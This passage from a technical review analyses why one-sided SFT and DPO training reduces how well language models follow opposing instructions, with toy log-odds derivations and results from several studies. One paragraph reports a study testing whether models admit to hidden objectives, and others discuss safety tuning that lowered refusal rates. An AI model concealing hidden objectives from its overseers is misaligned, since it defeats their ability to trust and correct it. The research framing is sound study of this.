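Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, examined the same question across more than 90 tasks, many of which require a model to use a description and some examples to predict what a particular person would say. They compared released instruction-tuned models with the pretrained models they were built from. Accuracy was significantly lower after instruction tuning in 35 of 76 comparisons and higher in 7. They then used SFT to train the pretrained models on many such tasks, with varied task descriptions. On held-out tasks from other sources, accuracy matched the pretrained model's in 10 of 15 comparisons, exceeded it in 3 and fell below it in 2.

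SFT on varied tasks therefore doesn't have to reduce steerability. But the two kinds of training differed in much more than variety. The released models went through their developers' full post-training, while Sorensen and colleagues trained for a single pass on data that also included examples of each person's answers. They list several possible causes for the reduced steerability, including too much training on tasks with a single right answer.

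Two papers on system prompts fit the idea that models need practice with varied conditions, but again, neither isolates the effect of a fixed or missing system prompt during training. In *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning on data built around realistic system prompts made models considerably better at following such prompts. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026) attributes models' difficulty in leaving the helpful-assistant role to strong habits from post-training.

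Two findings also count against a simple rule that models learn to ignore whatever stays constant. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) trained models to admit factual errors and then tested whether they would also admit to hidden objectives. Training with a system prompt that told the model to admit factual errors made it less honest about hidden objectives, while training with one that described a person of uncompromising honesty made it more honest about them. A system prompt can therefore influence what a model learns even when the model doesn't need to follow it to tell the training examples apart.

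The other finding comes from Lin and colleagues' Sokoban experiments, in which they trained Qwen with the names of the moves fixed. After training on worked reasoning as well as the final move, it solved 80% of puzzles with numbered moves, compared with none after training on moves alone. Perhaps reasoning first let the model take the new names into account. In both cases the instruction about names was constant and so carried no information about the target, which means something else in the training determined whether the model followed a new instruction.

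## Second explanation: the preferred answer spreads to every condition

A prompt with the line about individual autonomy and a prompt with the line about group loyalty have the same question, the same format and nearly all the same words. The model processes both with the same weights, so most of its computation is the same for both. If training makes the swimming answer more likely after the autonomy line, it will probably make that answer more likely after the group line too. This is spillover, a change under one condition caused by training under another condition or with no condition. The model may still react to the group line, but its preference for swimming has grown so much under every condition that the reaction no longer changes the answer.

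Unlike a lack of training under s-, spillover would explain why a model loses a behaviour it already had and why it gives the preferred answer when it fails.

### How one update changes two conditions

Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, works out how a training step on one example changes a network's prediction on another. In one demonstration with handwritten digits, after a single step on an image of a 4, the network also gave the label "4" more probability for an image of a 9, which looks similar. The wrong label became more likely for the 9 because the network processes the two images in similar ways. Its prediction for a 0 hardly changed.

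The same calculation works for a model that can only choose between the swimming answer and the lunch answer. Its probability of swimming under condition s is σ(z(s)), so the SFT loss on the swimming answer under s+ is −log σ(z(s+)). Let g+ be the gradient of z(s+), a list with one number for each weight in the model, which gives the rate at which z(s+) rises as that weight increases. Let g- be the same list for z(s-). One training step with learning rate η changes the weights by

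`Δθ = η (1 − σ(z(s+))) g+`

The factor in brackets is the probability of the lunch answer under s+, so the steps shrink as the model becomes more certain. For a small step, the change in each log-odds is the inner product of its gradient with the change in the weights (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results):

`Δz(s+) = η (1 − σ(z(s+))) (g+ · g+)`

`Δz(s-) = η (1 − σ(z(s+))) (g- · g+)`

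Dividing the second line by the first removes the learning rate and the bracket:

`Δz(s-) = ρ Δz(s+), where ρ = (g- · g+) / (g+ · g+)`

The number ρ is the share of the change under s+ that carries over to s-. In this two-answer model, the DPO loss also depends on the weights only through z(s+), so switching to DPO changes the size of each step but not its direction, and ρ stays the same. A real language model can give many other answers, and the two losses change its weights in different directions.

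A model with two weights shows what determines ρ. Suppose the first weight raises z under both lines, and the second raises z under the autonomy line but lowers it under the group line. If z is three times as sensitive to the first weight as to the second, the gradients are (3, 1) and (3, −1), and ρ is (9 − 1)/(9 + 1), or 0.8. If z is equally sensitive to both, ρ is 0, and if z is more sensitive to the second, ρ is negative. The claim that the two prompts share most of their processing therefore means that changes to the shared part have the larger effect on z.

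Suppose the untrained model follows each line 90% of the time, and training under the autonomy line raises the rate of the swimming answer there from 90% to 99%. The table shows what happens under the group line if ρ stays constant.

| ρ | Lunch answer under the group line, before → after | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% → 45% | Swimming gains as much log-odds under the group line as under the autonomy line |
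| 0.8 | 90% → 57% | Most of the gain carries over |
| 0 | 90% → 90% | Training under one line leaves the other alone |
| −0.8 | 90% → 98% | Practice with one line also makes the model follow the other more reliably |

A gain of nine percentage points under s+ can therefore come with a loss of 45 points under s-. If training continues until the swimming answer reaches 99.9% under the autonomy line, the lunch answer falls to 7.5% under s- when ρ is 1. A developer who checked only the trained condition would see almost no change during this additional training.

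Ren calls two training examples contradictory if learning one lowers the model's confidence in the other. When ρ is positive, "autonomy line, go swimming" and "group line, join the colleagues" are contradictory, although a person could easily follow both. Ordinary training can resolve such conflicts. In Ren's image experiments, the prediction for a hard example first moved toward the labels of similar examples and only later toward its own label. One-sided training has no examples under s-, so nothing moves the prediction back toward "join the colleagues".

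The derivation holds for one small step, and ρ can change as the weights change. Ren found that the influence of different digits on one another stayed fairly stable during training, but that was in a small image classifier. Neither Dierking and colleagues nor Gallego measured the gradients needed to calculate ρ for their conditions, so their experiments provide only indirect evidence for spillover.

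### The safety scores as log-odds

Gallego's one-sided DPO model based on OpenHermes became somewhat more obedient to the harmless prompt and far less obedient to the uncensored one. The second change looks much larger, but percentages compress differences near 0 and 100. Converting the scores into log-odds, which Gallego doesn't do, makes the two changes easier to compare:

| System prompt | Safe answers, before → after | Log-odds of a safe answer, before → after | Shift toward safe answers |
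|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 73% → 96% | 1.0 → 3.2 | 2.2 |
| Uncensored | 15% → 88% | −1.7 → 2.0 | 3.7 |

The model's answers under both prompts shifted in the same direction, by amounts of the same order of magnitude. A broad shift toward safe answers could therefore explain most of the pattern, without a separate process that weakens obedience to the uncensored prompt.

The ratio of 3.7 to 2.2, about 1.7, is not an estimate of ρ, because the shift under the harmless prompt depends on a score near the ceiling, where small differences in the score change the log-odds a lot. If 99% of the answers had been safe instead of 96%, that shift would have been 3.6, and the shifts under the two prompts would have been almost equal. In Gallego's second run, OpenHermes reached 100% under the harmless prompt, which has no finite log-odds. The same is true of both of SOLAR's scores after DPO.

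Averaging over requests also distorts the comparison. Suppose the log-odds of a safe answer are −3 on half of the requests and +3 on the other half, so half of all answers are safe. If training adds 2 on every request, the share of safe answers rises to 63%, and the log-odds of that share rise by only about 0.5, roughly a quarter of the true shift. The scores therefore show that safe answers became more likely under both prompts, but not which prompt had the larger shift.

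### More training and weaker regularization

If ρ is positive and fairly stable, anything that raises z further in training also raises it further under the dispreferred condition. More training steps should do this, and so should weaker regularization (a smaller penalty for moving away from the starting model). Dierking and colleagues found that both reduced steerability on multiple-choice questions.

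Their training prompts contained no principle, so the relevant ratio is the change in z under an opposed principle divided by the change under the plain prompt. In the two-weight example, training without a line changes only the first weight. This raises z by the same amount under both lines, so the ratio is exactly 1.

Spillover also predicts the order of the changes. With no instruction, z starts near zero on many questions, so a modest increase is enough to change the model's choice. Under an opposed instruction, z starts well below zero and has further to rise. The default should therefore move before steerability falls. In the SFT runs, the models chose the trained side by default on nearly all held-out questions early in the first pass through the data, while steerability took longer to fall. The weakest DPO setting stopped between the two stages, with the default moved but most of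 the steerability intact.

The DPO runs are better evidence for the effect of pressure, because Dierking and colleagues used the same questions and the same number of training examples at every setting. The length of training therefore can't explain why steerability fell much further at the strongest setting than at the weakest. But these runs don't rule out general damage to the model, because a weaker constraint to stay close to the starting model also allows more of that damage.

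The change also spreads to topics kept out of training. After SFT, Llama chose the trained side by default on 99% of questions about work and family, neither of which was in the training data. Two versions of the same question with different principles share much more text than a question about schools and a question about relatives. If training carries over from one topic to another, it probably also carries over from one version of a question to another.

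Llama's written answers provide a more direct check, because the seven-point scale records how far an answer moved as well as which side it took. On this scale, 7 is the trained side and 1 is the opposed side:

| Instruction | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the opposed side | 1.72 | 2.88 | +1.16 |
| None | 4.00 | 6.09 | +2.09 |
| Take the trained side | 6.28 | 6.59 | +0.31 |

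All three averages moved toward the trained side, as spillover predicts. The change under the opposed instruction was a little over half the change without an instruction. The small change in the last row is less informative because answers there were already close to the top of the scale. The gap between the averages under the two instructions shrank from 4.56 to 3.71 points, so the model kept most of its response to the instructions.

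This explanation fits less well with the finding that, on the five scales where Llama had a clear leaning before training, steerability fell faster when training pushed against that leaning. Suppose Llama leans toward the group. If training toward the individual adds the same amount to z with and without a principle in the prompt, the instruction to put the group first should keep working for longer than the opposite instruction would in a run trained toward the group, because the old leaning supports it. Training against a leaning begins with larger steps, because the model gives the wrong answer more often, but these only help that run catch up with the one that started closer to its target, not overtake it. A ratio below 1 makes the mismatch worse. The result would fit a ratio above 1, which would mean that z is more sensitive to training when the prompt contains an opposed principle,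 or a ratio that changes during training, but nobody knows whether either is correct.

In a clearer counterexample from the reinforcement learning runs, steerability fell at the weak setting even though the default hadn't moved to the trained side. The probability of answering with one of the two letters had dropped from above 0.9 to 0.13, so the model was mostly producing outputs that were neither answer. The log-odds z doesn't show this drop because it compares only the two answers. Spillover can therefore be a major cause of lost steerability, but it isn't the only one.

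### Could a stronger instruction undo it?

If training has only shifted z upward, a sufficiently forceful instruction should bring it back down. If the model still chooses swimming after the most forceful request, the shift does not seem to be the whole explanation.

Llama failed almost every question in the multiple-choice test even though the instruction was an absolute command. But Dierking and colleagues didn't vary the instruction's strength, so the experiment can't show whether a milder instruction would have failed sooner or a different one would have succeeded.

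A defender of the spillover explanation has two replies. First, forceful prompts contain the same question and options as the training prompts, so training raises z there too, even if z starts lower. Second, at the strongest DPO setting, z would have to rise by about 44 to bring the loss down to 0.11. An instruction that made the lunch answer a million times as likely as the swimming answer would only take z from zero to about −14. Training may have stopped far short of 44, but the loss keeps falling as z rises well beyond what any wording could offset.

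These replies also make spillover hard to refute, since one can attribute any failed instruction to a larger shift. Measuring z under several instructions, from a mild hint to an absolute command, would be more informative than counting choices. If training only shifts z, every value should rise by about the same amount. If the model has stopped responding to instructions, the differences between the values should shrink toward zero. Llama's written answers look more like the first case, because the averages under the two instructions are still 3.71 points apart. The multiple-choice results can't distinguish the two cases, because a model that picks swimming under both instructions might have log-odds of 1 and 10 or of 10 and 10.

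### Examples as a stronger form of prompting

A user can also show the model examples of the answers they want. Sorensen and colleagues did this in many of their prompts when they compared pretrained and instruction-tuned models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. These prompts included earlier answers from the person whose next answer the model had to predict. They tried three prompt formats for the instruction-tuned models and reported the best, so an unsuitable format is unlikely to explain poor results.

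The instruction-tuned models often predicted less accurately, but the larger change was in the probability they gave the right answer. In one task, based on the World Values Survey, the prompt held up to 21 of a person's earlier answers. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma model's accuracy fell from 42.1% before instruction tuning to 40.4% after. Its loss, the average negative log-probability of the person's actual answer, rose from 1.50 to 4.10, which means the geometric mean probability of that answer fell from about 22% to under 2%.

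This was part of a wider pattern. On tasks with a fixed set of answers, the loss was higher after instruction tuning in all 50 comparisons for Gemma and Qwen. For Llama, it was higher in 11 of 25 and lower in 3. On tasks with free-text answers, it was higher in 117 of 144 comparisons across the three model families and lower in only 2.

The instruction-tuned models hadn't become bad at using examples in general. When Sorensen and colleagues ran the same test on eight benchmarks of general ability, accuracy rose in 8 of 24 comparisons and fell in 2. On those benchmarks, examples mainly help a model apply knowledge it already has, whereas predicting a particular person's opinions may require it to set aside the answer it would otherwise give.

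Sorensen and colleagues hypothesize that instruction tuning may give models strong priors that examples can hardly override, but they leave testing this to later work. Their hypothesis would fit spillover, because a large shift in the log-odds would leave a model very confident in its usual answer even when the prompt calls for a different one. However, the released models' post-training involved much more than a single one-sided preference. A model's loss can also be higher because it assigns more probability to a different wording of the answer. The comparison is therefore good evidence that post-training often reduces this kind of steerability, but only weak evidence about why.

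The decline may not be steady, either. Dierking and colleagues cite *Context-parametric inversion*, a 2025 study by Goyal and colleagues of how models handle a prompt that contradicts facts they have memorised. During instruction tuning, the models relied on the prompt more at first, then less. Spillover from a one-sided preference would produce only the decrease. The early increase suggests that instruction tuning also teaches models to use the prompt, and that this effect is at first stronger than whatever later reduces their reliance on it.

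## Third explanation: what each loss does to the dispreferred answer

The log-odds z compares two answers, so it can rise because y+ becomes more likely, y- becomes less likely, or both change by different amounts. SFT and DPO change the two probabilities differently, which could affect whether a trained model can still give y-. SFT on preferred answers often makes even the dispreferred ones more likely.

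In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) fine-tuned a small model, OPT-350M, on only the chosen answers from a dataset of conversations with an assistant. The log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers rose together, and the rejected answer was sometimes the more likely of the two. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-70B-Chat on correct solutions to school maths problems. The log-probabilities of both the correct and incorrect solutions in the data rose, yet the share of test problems that the model solved also went up, from 55.6% to 65.2%.

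### Three competing answers

These results are compatible because a long answer has a tiny probability both before and after training. If its log-probability rises from −100 to −80, the answer becomes about 485 million times as likely, but the model would still produce it less than once in 10³⁴ attempts. What a model writes depends on how probable each possible answer is compared with all the others.

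Suppose the model recommends swimming with probability 0.20, recommends lunch with the colleagues with probability 0.10, and says something else with probability 0.70. Each of these three answers has a score, called a logit. To get the probabilities, the model exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum of all three results. We assume for now that training can change each logit independently.

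One SFT step of size 1 on the swimming answer raises its logit by 1 − 0.20 = 0.80 and lowers each other answer's logit by that answer's own probability, which is 0.10 for lunch and 0.70 for everything else. A step like those in DPO also raises the swimming logit by 0.80, but it lowers the lunch logit by 0.80 and leaves the rest unchanged.

| | Swimming (y+) | Lunch (y-) | Everything else | Odds of lunch against swimming |
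|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 1 to 2 |
| After one SFT step | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 1 to 4.9 |
| After one DPO-like step | 0.37 | 0.04 | 0.59 | 1 to 9.9 |

The SFT step slightly raised the lunch answer's probability, to 0.102 (rounded to 0.10 in the table). The answer's logit fell, but the logit of everything else fell much further. The lunch answer's probability still fell relative to that of the swimming answer, which became two and a half times as likely. A second SFT step would lower the lunch answer's probability to 0.08.

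The small rise depends on treating everything else as one answer. If a thousand answers shared the 0.70, SFT would barely change their logits, and the lunch answer would fall to 0.07 after one step, though its odds against swimming would still be 1 to 4.9. In real models, rejected answers probably become more likely because they resemble the chosen ones. Hong and colleagues suggest that SFT adapts the model to a whole domain, such as dialogue, and that its loss has no term to keep rejected answers in that domain from becoming more likely.

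This resemblance also limits how far the example applies. In both experiments, SFT raised the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers together and did little to separate them. On the value questions, it separated the two sides almost completely. One likely reason is that the favoured action on those questions always came from the same end of the scale, while a correct and an incorrect solution to a maths problem can share most of their words.

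### When there are only two answers

In the two-answer model used above to work out spillover, SFT and DPO push z in the same direction and differ only in the size of their steps. The slopes of the two losses are

`SFT: dL/dz = −(1 − σ(z))`

`DPO: dL/dz = −β (1 − σ(β [z − z_ref]))`

In this example, SFT lowers the probability of lunch even though lunch doesn't appear in its formula, because any increase in the probability of swimming has to come from lunch.

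The two losses do differ in how quickly their slopes shrink as z rises. If z rises from zero to 5, the odds of swimming become about 150 times higher, and the slope of the SFT loss shrinks to about 1% of its starting value. With β at 0.1, the slope of the DPO loss is still at about 75% of its starting value. But in this two-answer case, a developer could get the same result from either method by changing the learning rate or the number of steps. Any difference between SFT and DPO other than how far z has moved must therefore involve the probability of answers outside the pair.

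This affects how to read multiple-choice studies. Dierking and colleagues' SFT loss for Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 covers only the two listed options, as does their steering test. Such a test can show that z has risen too far, but not whether a third answer has become more likely or whether SFT and DPO differ in this respect. Researchers can check by also reporting the total probability of the two letters, as Dierking and colleagues did for some runs.

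Outside the two-answer case, Tajwar and colleagues found that methods that push down particular answers generally did better than those that only raise good ones. The advantage was largest when the starting model rarely gave the best answers. Their explanation is that SFT raises the probability of all the good answers in the data, while methods that also push answers down can quickly move probability onto a few of the good ones. This could help DPO establish a new default, but it doesn't show what happens to y- when a user asks for it.

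### How DPO can make both answers less likely

DPO often lowers the probability of the preferred answer too. When Pang and colleagues used plain DPO to train on pairs of correct and incorrect maths solutions, the log-probability of the correct solutions fell while the gap between correct and incorrect solutions kept growing. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) found in *Rethinking DPO* that both answers became less likely in a model with half a billion parameters, and that the rejected answer's probability fell faster. Since both became less likely, other answers must have become more likely. Cho and colleagues trained on 1% of a dataset for 100 passes to make the trend easy to see, so the size of the effect may not be typical.

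The DPO loss allows this because it depends on a ratio. Halving the probability of the lunch answer changes z by as much as doubling that of the swimming answer. The lunch answer's probability also has more room to fall than the swimming answer's has to rise. If the swimming answer starts at 0.20, its probability can rise at most fivefold, which adds 1.6 to z. With β at 0.1, z must rise by about 22 to bring the loss down to 0.11, so more than 20 of that would have to come from making the lunch answer less likely. Long written answers start from far lower probabilities, so they have much more room to rise.

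The loss allows y+ to fall, but this doesn't explain why it falls. With independent logits, a DPO step always raises y+, as it did in the table. Two features of real language models can change this.

One is that pushing down an unlikely answer can also lower the preferred one. Suppose we push down only the lunch answer in the three-answer example, with a step of size 1. This lowers the lunch logit by 0.90 and raises every other logit by that answer's probability, so by 0.20 for swimming and 0.70 for everything else. The new probabilities are 0.14 for swimming, 0.02 for lunch and 0.83 for everything else. The most likely answer has gained probability, while both others, including the preferred one, have lost it. Ren calls this the squeezing effect and uses it to explain why DPO can lower both answers.

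The DPO-like step in the table didn't have this side effect because the upward push on "swimming" has an equal and opposite one, which cancels it. In answers longer than one token, the side effects no longer cancel exactly. Once the two answers diverge, the upward push applies to words that follow "go swimming" and the downward push to words that follow "join them", so each changes a different set of probabilities.

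A toy model with independent logits is much simpler than a language model. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) defends a similar simplification, a classifier with fixed features, on the grounds that earlier work reproduced the squeezing effect in it and that several of the classifier's other behaviours also appear when researchers fine-tune real language models.

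The effect depends on how likely the dispreferred answer is when training pushes it down. If lunch had started at 0.50 and everything else at 0.30, the same push would have freed enough probability for swimming to rise from 0.20 to 0.26. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process images and text, attributes squeezing to "easy negatives", dispreferred answers to which the model already gives low probability. The DPO loss pushes less hard as z rises, but the paper argues that this often isn't enough to make the push on such answers harmless. One-sided training on many similar questions could create easy negatives, because each pair makes the dispreferred answers in later pairs less likely before training reaches them.

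### When the preferred and dispreferred answers are similar

The other feature is that language models represent similar answers in similar ways, so making one less likely can also make the other less likely. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term likelihood displacement for cases where the preferred answers become less likely even though the training loss falls. They call the displacement benign if the answers that become more likely are about as good as y+, and catastrophic if they are much worse or mean the opposite.

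Earlier work offered several reasons for displacement. According to Razin and colleagues, Tajwar and colleagues blamed limited model capacity and training on many examples or tokens. To remove most of these complications, Razin and colleagues ran DPO on a single prompt, which gave the model a statement to agree or disagree with in one word. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred word's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

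| Model | Preferred word over dispreferred word | Probability of the preferred word | Some of the words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

In the second row, displacement is harmless because the model still agrees with the statement. In the other two rows, the preferred and dispreferred words mean nearly the same thing, and words with the opposite meaning became more likely. So even one-word answers compete with words outside the pair, and a multiple-choice format alone doesn't create the two-answer case.

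For example, suppose a model represents words on a single axis from disagreement to agreement, with Never at −3, No at −2 and Yes at +2. A word's logit is its position multiplied by a number that summarises the model's state after reading the prompt. To favour No over Never, training has to move that state toward agreement, because No's position minus Never's is −2 − (−3) = +1. If the state moves by +0.5, the logits change by −1.5 for Never, −1 for No and +1 for Yes. Probabilities that start at 0.10, 0.60 and 0.30 then end at about 0.02, 0.21 and 0.77. No is now ten times as likely as Never instead of six times, so the DPO loss has fallen, but the model now mostly outputs Yes.

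Real models use thousands of dimensions, and training changes the word vectors too. Razin and colleagues prove more general versions of this argument and turn them into a measure of similarity, the CHES score:

`CHES = H+ · H- − H+ · H+`

Here H+ is the sum of the internal vectors the model computes before each token of y+, and H- is the same sum for y-. A high score means the model represents the two answers similarly. When Razin and colleagues trained models on groups of pairs with different scores, the preferred answers became less likely in high-scoring groups and more likely in low-scoring ones.

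They also used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests, with pairs of answers the model had written itself. For over 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals, so training often lowered the probability of one refusal in favour of another. The model's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% on the training requests, with similar drops on the test requests. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop.

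Adding an SFT term to the DPO loss also prevented it, though training on the filtered data raised refusal rates more. In Pang and colleagues' maths experiment, adding the SFT term kept the correct solutions from becoming less likely, and the model solved 73.1% of problems, compared with 61.8% for plain DPO.

These results make likelihood displacement a poor explanation for the failures under s-. In the lunch example and in Dierking and colleagues' data, the two answers take opposite sides, so a fall in one is less likely to lower the other. Razin and colleagues found that pairs of one refusal and one non-refusal, which are similar to Gallego's, tend to have lower scores than pairs of the same type. In Gallego's models, the preferred behaviour had become too dominant. They gave safe answers more often after training, whereas catastrophic displacement would have made them less safe.

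### A better margin without different behaviour

DPO can also improve training metrics without changing the model's behaviour. In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) describe three failed attempts to use DPO to make Brazilian Portuguese models refuse harmful requests. The best-documented attempt used pairs that each matched a good refusal with a harmful answer the model itself had given. After 153 steps, training accuracy was close to 100%, but the model refused none of 16 new harmful requests and none of four it had seen in training.

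Training made the refusals more likely and the harmful answers less likely, rather than lowering the probability of both. DPO software usually reports a reward for each answer, equal to β times the change in its log-probability. The average reward was +0.85 for the refusals and −0.18 for the harmful answers, a margin of 1.03. With β at 0.1, a typical refusal had become about 4,900 times as likely as before, and the paired harmful answer about a sixth as likely. The odds had therefore shifted by a factor of about 30,000 in favour of the refusal.

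A DPO margin has no maximum, so the margin of 1.03 that Menezes and colleagues call perfect can increase further, and the corresponding loss of about 0.31 is still some way from zero. The accuracy is the share of pairs in which the refusal has become more likely relative to the harmful answer since the start of training, so it can reach 100% while the harmful answer is still far more likely than the refusal.

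Even a change by a factor of 30,000 may not affect what the model writes. Menezes and colleagues point out that the training measure compares two fixed texts, while the model's behaviour depends heavily on the first token it generates. If training raises the probability of a refusal's first word from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, a model that always picks the most likely word will begin as before. Making one harmful answer less likely also leaves many others to the same request, most of which never appear in the data.

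The evidence for this case is limited. The results come from the project's previous model, and Menezes and colleagues didn't repeat the run. With only 16 requests, a model that refused 10% of the time would have a 19% chance of refusing none. A later attempt on the new model, with pairs from other sources, also failed, but Menezes and colleagues give few details. SFT on refusals worked, and the final model refused 97.2% of 218 new requests. The SFT runs used different data from the DPO runs, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the loss.

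A large change in the log-odds z, measured on two particular texts, doesn't establish that the model's behaviour has changed. A model could recommend lunch in many different words, so a researcher who wants to know whether it can still do so should look at the answers it writes.

### What the loss changes under the dispreferred condition

So far, every calculation in this section is about a single prompt. Neither loss contains the line about group loyalty, so the choice between SFT and DPO affects the answer under that line only if training spills over to it. If it does, the two losses may cause different failures.

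Suppose that under the group line the model starts with probabilities of 0.05 for swimming, 0.60 for lunch and 0.35 for everything else, and that the changes in the logits carry over completely. For a fair comparison, we can use a smaller DPO-like step of 0.45 in each direction, which changes the odds between swimming and lunch as much as the SFT step does.

| Under the group line | Swimming | Lunch | Everything else |
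|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| After the SFT step | 0.13 | 0.66 | 0.21 |
| After the DPO-like step | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.43 |

The odds of lunch against swimming fall from 12:1 to 4.9:1 after either step. Lunch is still the most likely answer by a wide margin after the SFT step, but after the DPO-like step the model gives it less than half the time, mainly because other answers have become more likely. With enough further SFT, swimming would overtake lunch. A model trained with SFT might therefore fail mostly by recommending swimming, while one trained with DPO might also fail by saying something else, such as suggesting that the colleagues move their lunch.

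No experiment described so far tests this prediction. A test would require training two copies of the same model, one with each loss, until z has changed by the same amount in both, then sorting their written answers under s- as preferred, dispreferred or neither.

Some evidence also suggests that DPO doesn't make models ignore instructions in general. Cho and colleagues tested models on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as limits on length. Their smallest model scored 23.0 after SFT and 25.3 after further training with plain DPO. The model could follow these instructions and still give the kind of answer that training rewarded. The choice of loss can change how fast the dispreferred answer becomes less likely and which answers replace it, but neither loss by itself explains why a model stops giving that answer when explicitly asked.

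## Fourth explanation: the dispreferred answer is a harder target

People usually have reasons for rejecting an answer, and those reasons might make that kind of answer harder for a model to give well, whichever side training favours. The earlier explanations, by contrast, all attribute the problem to some effect of training on one side.

This explanation combines several claims. Rejected answers may be worse or more varied than preferred ones, so they may not show a clear behaviour that a model could learn. The condition that asks for them may describe them less accurately. Earlier training for safety and helpfulness may have pushed the model away from them. Or the model may give them well enough, but the judge marks them down. In that last case, part of the gap would be measurement error. In the others, the gap would be real but would come from the content or the model's earlier training.

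### Learning from rejected answers

A user who prefers y- to y+ may not be well served by either. One question in Balepur and colleagues' data asks where to find legal advice about preventing injuries. The rejected answer is a single sentence recommending the website of the CDC, the US public health agency. The inferred user is direct and likes concise, specific sources. That user might prefer this sentence to a long answer, but an equally short answer that named a legal service would be better still. The comparison shows only that this user prefers y- to y+, whereas SFT on y- treats it as the ideal answer.

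DPO with a reversed pair has a different problem, because it rewards whatever distinguishes y- from y+. If the rejected answer is both shorter and less accurate, the loss can fall when the model becomes either briefer or less accurate. Balepur and colleagues similarly suggest that DPO may overfit to the bad qualities that led people to reject these answers.

To test whether rejected answers are useful for training, they trained models on chosen answers, rejected answers, or both, always with the matching user descriptions. The table shows results for test descriptions of users who prefer the rejected answer. Each score combines the gains in suiting the user and in general quality over a model trained with the same method but without descriptions. The SFT and DPO columns therefore have different baselines, so scores are comparable only within a column.

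| Training data | SFT, HHH | SFT, Mnemonic | DPO, HHH | DPO, Mnemonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen answers | 17.4 | 29.6 | 19.6 | 25.9 |
| Rejected answers | 21.5 | 26.7 | −5.0 | −19.6 |
| Both | 12.3 | 21.9 | 2.1 | 20.3 |

With SFT, rejected answers were about as useful as chosen ones on these two datasets. On the advice questions in BeaverTails, SFT brought little gain with any training set (0.9 with chosen answers, −3.8 with rejected and 3.2 with both). With DPO, training on rejected answers alone made the model worse than the baseline. Adding them to the chosen answers reduced the gain, most of all on BeaverTails, where it fell from 12.9 to −19.0.

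If rejected answers didn't define a learnable behaviour, SFT on them should have failed too. The DPO results look more like the problem with reversed pairs described above, although each result comes from a single run and the Mnemonic training set for DPO had only 132 pairs.

The combined score also hides a difference between suiting the user and quality, which matters for steerability. On HHH, the DPO model trained on chosen answers won 85% of the decided comparisons on suiting the user and 35% on quality. After training on both kinds of answer, it won 90% on suiting the user but only 12% on quality. On Mnemonic, the share for suiting the user stayed at 88%, while quality fell from 37% to 32%. Two-sided DPO therefore left these models at least as good at adapting to users with less common preferences, but the judge rated their answers lower on quality. Balepur and colleagues wanted answers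 that were good as well as personal, so they had good reason to leave rejected answers out of their main training, but their results don't show that a model can't learn to give the dispreferred kind of answer.

By contrast, the DPO model trained only on rejected answers won just 51% of the decided comparisons of how well answers suited the user on Mnemonic, so its descriptions gave it almost no advantage over a model without any.

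A test without training is also evidence against the idea that rejected answers are always poor material. Balepur and colleagues put five example answers with matching descriptions in the prompt of an otherwise unchanged model. On Mnemonic, examples from rejected answers produced a gain of 69.1, compared with 9.5 for examples from chosen answers. On HHH, neither kind made much difference. The Mnemonic result may depend heavily on which five examples were in the prompt, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that students rejected these memory aids because they were bad.

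The rejected answers don't seem much more varied either. In BeaverTails, their descriptions often specify short, direct answers, which is a fairly consistent style. The rejected memory aids also had a recognisable style, as their descriptions often mentioned stories and romance.

### How well the descriptions fit

A condition can only steer a model toward y- if it describes y- correctly. To check this, Balepur and colleagues gave GPT-4o a question, both answers and an inferred description, and asked which answer the described user would prefer. They counted a description as accurate if GPT-4o picked the answer that the description was meant to explain. Descriptions by Llama-3.1 405B, the best open model at writing them, were accurate 91% of the time, and accuracy was 6 percentage points higher for chosen answers than for rejected ones. If the two kinds had equal weight in the average, accuracy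 was about 94% for chosen answers and 88% for rejected ones.

So there were perhaps twice as many unsuitable descriptions for rejected answers, but still few overall. Even if 12% of the descriptions in two-sided training called for the wrong answer, which is the worst case, a model that matched this data perfectly would still give the right kind of answer 88% of the time. An inaccuracy of this size can't turn a steerable model into one that almost never complies.

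The gap may come from GPT-4o's judgments rather than from the descriptions. GPT-4o agreed with human raters 90% of the time, so some of the apparent errors are probably its own. If it tends to favour the chosen answer regardless of the user, descriptions of the rejected answer would look worse than they are.

Three PhD students also rated 80 of the descriptions. They found both kinds plausible, but thought the ones for rejected answers applied to slightly fewer people. Rejected answers therefore seem to reflect less common preferences more than incoherent ones. However, Balepur and colleagues had already removed answers that BeaverTails labels unsafe, so an unfiltered dataset would contain more rejected answers that hardly any reasonable user would want.

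The problem hardly arises in value experiments, because "Put loyalty to the group first" describes the lunch answer at least as well as the line about autonomy describes the swimming answer.

### What the judge rewards

The judge in the main comparisons was Prometheus, a language model trained to evaluate answers. Its input for rating quality included the question and the two answers but not the description of the user. Its ratings therefore could not account for a two-sentence answer being short because the user had asked for brevity.

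The effect on the scores can be large. On BeaverTails, the DPO model trained with descriptions of users who prefer chosen answers won 88% of the decided comparisons on suiting those users and 89% on suiting users who prefer rejected answers. But its share of wins on quality was 49% for the first group and only 24% for the second, so the combined gain dropped from 36.8 to 12.9. Balepur and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off, noting that an answer written for one kind of user appeals to fewer people.

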